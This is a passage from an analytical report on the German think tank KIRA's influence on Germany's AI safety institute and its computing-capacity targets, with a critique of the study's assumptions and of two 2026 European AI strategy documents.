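The timing also suggests that KIRA was not the main cause of the decision. Germany made its promise in Seoul before Privitera and Leicht published their first article, and German AI researchers had called for an institute in an open letter before Fox and Leicht did. The decision came nearly fifteen months after KIRA's paper but soon after the alarm over Mythos, and Wildberger named the model when he explained what the institute was for.

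Bitkom, which represents more than 2,300 companies, also asked for almost the same institute in 2026. It would be a federally owned GmbH with no regulatory powers, an exemption from the pay rule and later access to classified material. Bitkom wanted more money than KIRA did, at least €100 million for the first two years and €75 million a year after that. Bitkom does not cite KIRA. It may have taken the idea of a GmbH from KIRA, which had published it more than a year earlier, but both organisations were openly trying to copy the British institute under German law.

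It is less clear which of them first asked for the pay exemption. In their paper, Fox and Leicht mention only competitive conditions for recruits. The explicit demand appears in a version of KIRA's register entry from 30 June 2026, after the government's decision.

Other lobbyists registered their calls for an institute too late to have influenced that decision. The German AI companies' association, KI Bundesverband, did so on 29 June 2026 (Lobbyregister's *Schaffung eines AI Safety Institut* (2026)), and OpenAI followed in August (Lobbyregister's *Errichtung eines KI-Sicherheitsinstituts* (2026)). They and KIRA can still affect the institute's design.

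KIRA most plausibly contributed by helping to keep the idea under discussion and by having a detailed design ready before Mythos made the government want one. If the government now chooses a GmbH with its own law on pay, that would fit KIRA's advice closely, and Bitkom's equally well.

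## How much computing capacity Germany and Europe should build

KIRA's newest stated aim is to expand computing capacity for AI. In October 2025 it published a study with three possible targets for Germany in 2028. The German government set its own goal five months later, between the lowest and middle targets. In 2026 Fox and Privitera helped write two documents about Europe as a whole, neither published by KIRA. Both call for much more computing capacity but express less hope for European models than the study did.

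### The 2025 study

AI companies need large numbers of specialised chips to train a model and then to run it for users (inference). In *KI-Rechenzentren in Deutschland*, Fox, Schnitzer and Privitera (2025) asked how much of this computing capacity Germany would need by the end of 2028. Monika Schnitzer is an economist at LMU Munich and, when the study came out, chaired the expert council that assesses the German economy.

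They measure computing capacity in H100-equivalents. One unit is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. To convert another chip, they divide its speed at the lowest numerical precision it supports by the H100's speed at 8-bit precision. Nvidia's newer B200 performs 4,500 trillion operations per second and the H100 performs 1,979 trillion, so a B200 counts as 2.27 H100-equivalents.

Germany had less than 2% of the world's AI computing capacity, according to data from the research institute Epoch AI. Its largest system, Jupiter in Jülich, was equivalent to about 24,000 Nvidia H100 chips, while xAI's Colossus in Memphis was equivalent to about 275,000. The gap in announced projects was wider. Germany hoped for one EU-backed "gigafactory" with 100,000 chips, but there were plans for clusters of 5 million H100-equivalents in South Korea and 20 million in Abu Dhabi. Epoch AI's data cover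 only 10–20% of the world's supercomputer performance, and companies do not build everything they announce, so the announced plans are better evidence of ambition than of future capacity.

Fox and colleagues call a data centre "sovereign" only if it is in Germany or the EU and a German or European organisation runs it. An earlier version, Fox, Privitera and Schnitzer's *KI-Rechenzentren in Deutschland* (September 2025), states explicitly that capacity from a non-European cloud provider does not count, even if the building is in Germany. The chips may come from anywhere, because Europe will not make competitive ones in the next few years. Fox and colleagues recommend at least 200,000 H100-equivalents of sovereign capacity by 2028, for uses such as critical infrastructure and sensitive business data, but acknowledge that the exact need is hard to determine.

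The three targets are for all capacity in Germany, sovereign or not:

| | Low ambition | Medium ambition | High ambition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Run foreign models in key sectors | Run foreign models throughout business and government | Also train and run Germany's own top models |
| H100-equivalents, end of 2028 | 850,000 | 3.4 million | 6 million |
| Electrical power | 0.8 GW | 3.4 GW | 5.9 GW |
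| Share of expected world capacity | 0.4% | 1.5% | 2.7% |
| Public funding, including for the wider AI sector | Low tens of billions of euros | Around €50 billion | Low hundreds of billions |

All known projects together would bring Germany to at most 225,000 H100-equivalents, about a quarter of the lowest target. This figure is probably too low, because the study counts the gigafactory's 100,000 chips as H100s, and a plant that opens in 2027 or later would probably use newer ones. With B200s, the total would be about 350,000, or two fifths of the lowest target.

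Fox and colleagues leave the choice of target to the government but consider the highest one the most robust. If Germany pursues it and AI turns out to matter about as much as the internet, the country will have spent more than it needed to but will still benefit. If AI matters as much as the industrial revolution, the lower targets would leave Germany dependent on foreign technology. This comparison assumes the expensive strategy works. Germany could spend hundreds of billions and still end up with second-rate models, which would make the highest target the riskiest. Fox and colleagues do say that such a project would fail without exceptional political effort, and they suggest sharing the cost with countries such as France or Britain.

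### Which assumptions drive the numbers

The two lower targets come from one estimate of demand. Fox and colleagues start with the consultancy Deloitte's figure of 1.6 GW of data centre capacity in 2025. They assume it grows by 27% a year, the rate in the middle scenario of a model that McKinsey built for the British government, and arrive at 4.2 GW at the end of 2028. A B200 chip draws 1,000 watts, or about 2,230 watts with its share of other hardware and cooling, so 4.2 GW can power about 1.9 million of them, or 4.3 million H100-equivalents. The low target is to meet 20% of this demand within Germany, and the medium target is to meet 80%. Fox and colleagues chose these percentages to represent different levels of ambition.

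The starting point, Deloitte's figure of 1.6 GW, matters most. It is the capacity of large data centres that could in principle host AI, not the amount of AI computing that Germans wanted in 2025. Those data centres could hold about a million H100s, but by the study's other figures, Germany had fewer than 200,000 H100-equivalents. The research institute Borderstep put the capacity that Germany used for AI and supercomputing at just under 0.5 GW. The federal government regards Borderstep's estimates of data centre capacity as the most reliable.

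The number of years of growth also matters. At 27% a year, growing from 1.6 GW to 4.2 GW takes four years, which fits 2028 if the 1.6 GW figure is for the beginning of 2025. But Deloitte counts five years of growth from 2025 to 2030, which leaves only three years to 2028. The last two rows below show the results of the study's formula for these alternatives.

| Capacity in 2025 | Years of growth at 27% | Demand in 2028 (H100-equivalents) | 20% of demand | 80% of demand |
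|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 GW (the study) | 4 | 4.3 million | 850,000 | 3.4 million |
| 1.6 GW | 3 | 3.3 million | 670,000 | 2.7 million |
| 0.5 GW (Borderstep) | 4 | 1.3 million | 265,000 | 1.1 million |

With Borderstep's figure, the known projects would nearly meet the low target but still fall far short of the medium one. The case for building much more therefore holds if Germany wants to run most of its AI at home, but the study's claim that even the least ambitious strategy requires a large expansion is much weaker.

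Demand could also be higher than the study assumes. The study projects that the world's AI computing capacity will grow 2.25-fold each year, but German demand in its model grows only about 1.7-fold a year, even after allowing for better chips.

The high target comes from a separate calculation. Fox and colleagues assume that the computing power used to train a leading model keeps growing 3.5- to 4-fold a year, so that one training run at the end of 2028 takes 1.5 to 2.3 × 10²⁸ operations. To finish in 258 days, with chips running at 40% of their top speed, a developer would need 1.7 to 2.6 million H100-equivalents. Running the finished model for users takes an unknown number of additional chips. The estimated total ranges from 2.5 to 9.5 million, and the 6 million in the table is the midpoint. The bottom of the range is below the medium target, so the figure for Germany's own top models is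 a very rough guide.

### What Germany and the EU have decided

The study's recommendations deal mostly with permits and electricity. A data centre permit often takes two years or more in Germany but sometimes only a few months in Denmark. Connecting a new centre to the grid takes up to seven years, compared with one to three in the United States. Fox and colleagues therefore propose "special compute zones" where a single authority handles permits and a project counts as approved unless the authority raises a reasoned objection within, say, three to six months. They want the Chancellery to coordinate the expansion, as it did when Germany quickly built liquefied gas terminals in the 2022 energy crisis. They also want cheaper electricity for data centres, state guarantees to buy some of the computing power, and much better protection against sabotage and theft.

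On 18 March 2026 the German government adopted its *Rechenzentrumsstrategie* (data centre strategy), which aims to at least quadruple AI capacity by 2030, from about 0.5 GW to 2 GW. If capacity grew steadily, it would reach about 1.15 GW at the end of 2028, more than KIRA's low target but only a third of its medium target. Borderstep already expects about 2 GW for AI and supercomputing in 2030, so the government's goal is little more than the market may deliver anyway.

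The government names KIRA as the source of its figures, which it did not do when it founded the AI security institute. KIRA had sent the September version of the study to the digital ministry. The government misreads the range of 0.8 to 5.9 GW as a forecast, but the figures show how much capacity each strategy would require. It also complains that studies predicting a steep rise in demand give few details about their assumptions and models. This criticism is only partly fair to KIRA, which published its calculation but took the growth rate from a McKinsey model that outsiders cannot fully inspect.

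Some of the government's measures resemble KIRA's proposals. The government will develop a plan for preferred sites with special rules, look for ways to speed up permits, and press the European Commission to let data centres receive compensation for high electricity prices. But it sets no deadline for permits, makes the digital ministry rather than the Chancellery responsible for monitoring progress, and makes all extra spending subject to the budget. It also says that future demand for AI computing is unclear. If so, a cautious target makes sense, but data centres and grid connections take so long to build that Germany could not catch up quickly if demand surged.

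The government also wants at least one of the EU's gigafactories. The EU plans up to five, with about 100,000 chips each, and has earmarked €20 billion for them. It expects each to cost €3–5 billion, though Fox and colleagues cite another estimate of €6–8 billion. Public money can cover up to 35% of the construction cost, while private companies pay the rest and all the running costs. In March 2026 the German government expected the EU to choose the sites that summer. Fox and colleagues had thought a German gigafactory could open in 2027 at the earliest. Smaller centres are further along, as the EU has started on 19 "AI factories" in 16 member states and expects most to be running by the end of 2026, according to the European Commission's *What the EU does*.

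### Two plans for Europe

*Europe 2031*, published on 11 June 2026, is an 18,000-word story about a Commission official who cannot persuade her superiors to take AI seriously. It aims to "wake up the European continent", co-author Daan Juijn, who directs research at the Brussels think tank Arq Foundation, told Science|Business. The other authors include the investor Judith Dada, Michiel Bakker of MIT and Google DeepMind, and Fox. They wrote in a personal capacity, mostly in their free time. Leicht "heavily shaped the final storyline", according to *Europe 2031*, and Privitera gave feedback.

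In the story, Germany and France propose requiring European AI for critical public services in 2027. Organisations that have already switched to it have weaker defences when a wave of ransomware hits. In 2029 the United States rations access to its best models and halves the computing power that American cloud companies supply to most of Europe. By 2031 Washington is trying to take control of ASML, the Dutch company whose machines the whole AI industry depends on. The authors say the story describes a plausible kind of future and is not a prediction.

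They put Europe's share of the world's AI computing capacity at 5% and America's at 80%, according to Europe 2031's *Summary* (2026). The Centre for Future Generations' *The geopolitics of AGI* gives nearly the same figures, 5% and roughly 75%. The authors recommend:

- tens of gigawatts of data centres in Europe, built partly with American companies;
- an alliance with countries such as Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea;
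- labour laws that make it easier for companies to adopt AI and protect workers who lose their jobs;
- more support for robotics and industrial AI;
- a positive vision of what AI can do for society.

*A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* followed on 14 September 2026 and sets out a detailed plan for the EU and its member states. Schnitzer convened the group behind it. As editorial lead, Privitera settled disagreements and took final responsibility for the content. Fox and Leicht were among the research leads who drafted it, with Leicht listed under the Carnegie Endowment.

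The senior experts who advised on the strategy include the economists Philippe Aghion and Daron Acemoglu, former EU commissioner Margrethe Vestager, former Irish prime minister Leo Varadkar, and Bengio. It is not a consensus document, and contributors do not necessarily endorse all of it. The group took no money from companies, governments or EU institutions.

It warns that Europe could become irrevocably dependent on "a handful of foreign governments and individuals" (trend.at, *Experten mit Strategie für Erfolg Europas im KI-Wettbewerb*, 2026) and calls for decisive action before the end of 2026. An EU envoy gave a similarly short deadline in November (Euronews, *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China*, 2026).

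The strategy's target is for Europe to have 15% of the world's AI computing capacity by 2030, as Stanciuc (2026) reported for the technology news site The Next Web. That is about three times its present share. If world capacity keeps growing 2.25-fold a year, as the KIRA study assumed, Europe would need more than 70 times as much capacity at the end of 2030 as at the end of 2026. Growth may well slow, but even with much slower growth, Europe would need far more than five gigafactories.

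In 2025, KIRA's leaders considered leading German or European models the safest choice. A year later, Fox and his co-authors thought it unlikely that Europe could still compete in large language models. The September strategy focuses on guaranteed access to foreign models because a successful European project would be extremely expensive. KIRA's leaders now see computing capacity less as a means of building European models and more as a source of bargaining power.

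### The objections

Europe might build more computing capacity than it can use. New methods could make models cheaper to run, companies might adopt AI slowly, and chips lose value quickly if they sit idle. Fox and colleagues consider the risk of oversupply small even if Germany builds much faster. They point to the Chinese company DeepSeek, which said that the final training run of V3, the basis for its strong R1 model, had cost only $5.6 million. That figure left out chips, salaries and other costs, and a country needs capacity to run models however cheaply it can train them. This is a good reply to the claim that Europe needs hardly any new capacity, but it doesn't establish how much Europe needs. Fox and colleagues also warn that expensive data centres could stand partly idle if too few companies use them.

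Europe might also gain more by using other countries' AI well than by trying to match their spending. Businesses can profit from a technology without owning the infrastructure behind it, and money spent on data centres cannot go to training workers or modernising companies. The Belgian author Jo Caudron (2026) makes a version of this argument in *Why Europe must step out of this AI race*, a reply to *Europe 2031*. He wants Europe to seek the most useful models, which need not be the most powerful, and to excel at using them. He thinks fears of domination by an AI superpower are overblown, because no country could use AI as a weapon on that scale without bringing down the world order it also depends on.

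How much to build depends largely on whether foreign suppliers will keep selling. Caudron himself notes that Washington cut off European access to Anthropic's newest models one day after *Europe 2031* appeared. Lawfare reported in October 2026 that access had returned on 1 July. The episode showed that Europe can lose access overnight, even when nobody is attempting world domination. It is weaker evidence for building data centres, because European chips can't replace a model that an American company isn't allowed to supply. More capacity would help only if Europe could use it to bargain for access or to run good models that nobody can withdraw.

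American-run data centres may not provide that bargaining power. The US government could order an American operator to stop serving European customers, wherever its data centres are, and the German government notes that some foreign laws already bind such companies outside their home countries. These centres are not sovereign by the KIRA study's definition. Yet *Europe 2031*, which Fox co-wrote, recommends building with American providers.

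The paper replies that Europe cannot build enough alone. It calls for contracts that keep the data centres under European jurisdiction and guarantee access to the best models, and it argues that Europe gains more from being indispensable to others than from trying to be self-sufficient. The KIRA study is compatible with this, because its sovereign minimum of 200,000 H100-equivalents is only 6% of the medium target, and foreign companies could run the rest. A data centre on European soil gives European governments some power over its owner. But a contract will protect Europe in a serious dispute only if breaking it would harm US interests, so the most sensitive work should stay in centres that Europeans run.

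### Faster expansion and AI risk

KIRA's leaders want Europe to have more AI chips even though they warn that advanced AI could do great harm. *Europe 2031*, which Fox co-wrote, sees "a serious chance that advanced AI goes badly wrong", which in the worst cases could mean human extinction. It argues that a weak Europe could do little about this, whereas a strong one could press the United States and China to act more responsibly. It also strongly supports the EU's Code of Practice. Privitera's position appears to be similar. *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* names AI-enabled cyberattacks, biological attacks and loss of control as threats, and argues that even if the world avoids them, the wealth and power from AI will by default concentrate outside Europe.

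The two aims are most compatible when the new capacity runs existing models. A hospital or ministry that uses AI in a German data centre adds little to the race to build more dangerous systems. The study's high target is harder to reconcile with the warnings because meeting it would add another competitor to that race, though one that could set its own safety standards. The move towards foreign models in 2026 reduces this conflict, but building with American companies could still give the leading developers more customers, money and computing power.

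The claim that a stronger Europe would make AI safer is also hard to test. Leading AI companies justify their own race with a similar argument, that it is better for careful people to be at the front. Europe has a better case than most because it has passed binding rules for the most capable models. It is uncertain whether it would keep enforcing those rules while courting the companies they apply to, and *Europe 2031* itself describes a future in which the EU has too little power to enforce them.
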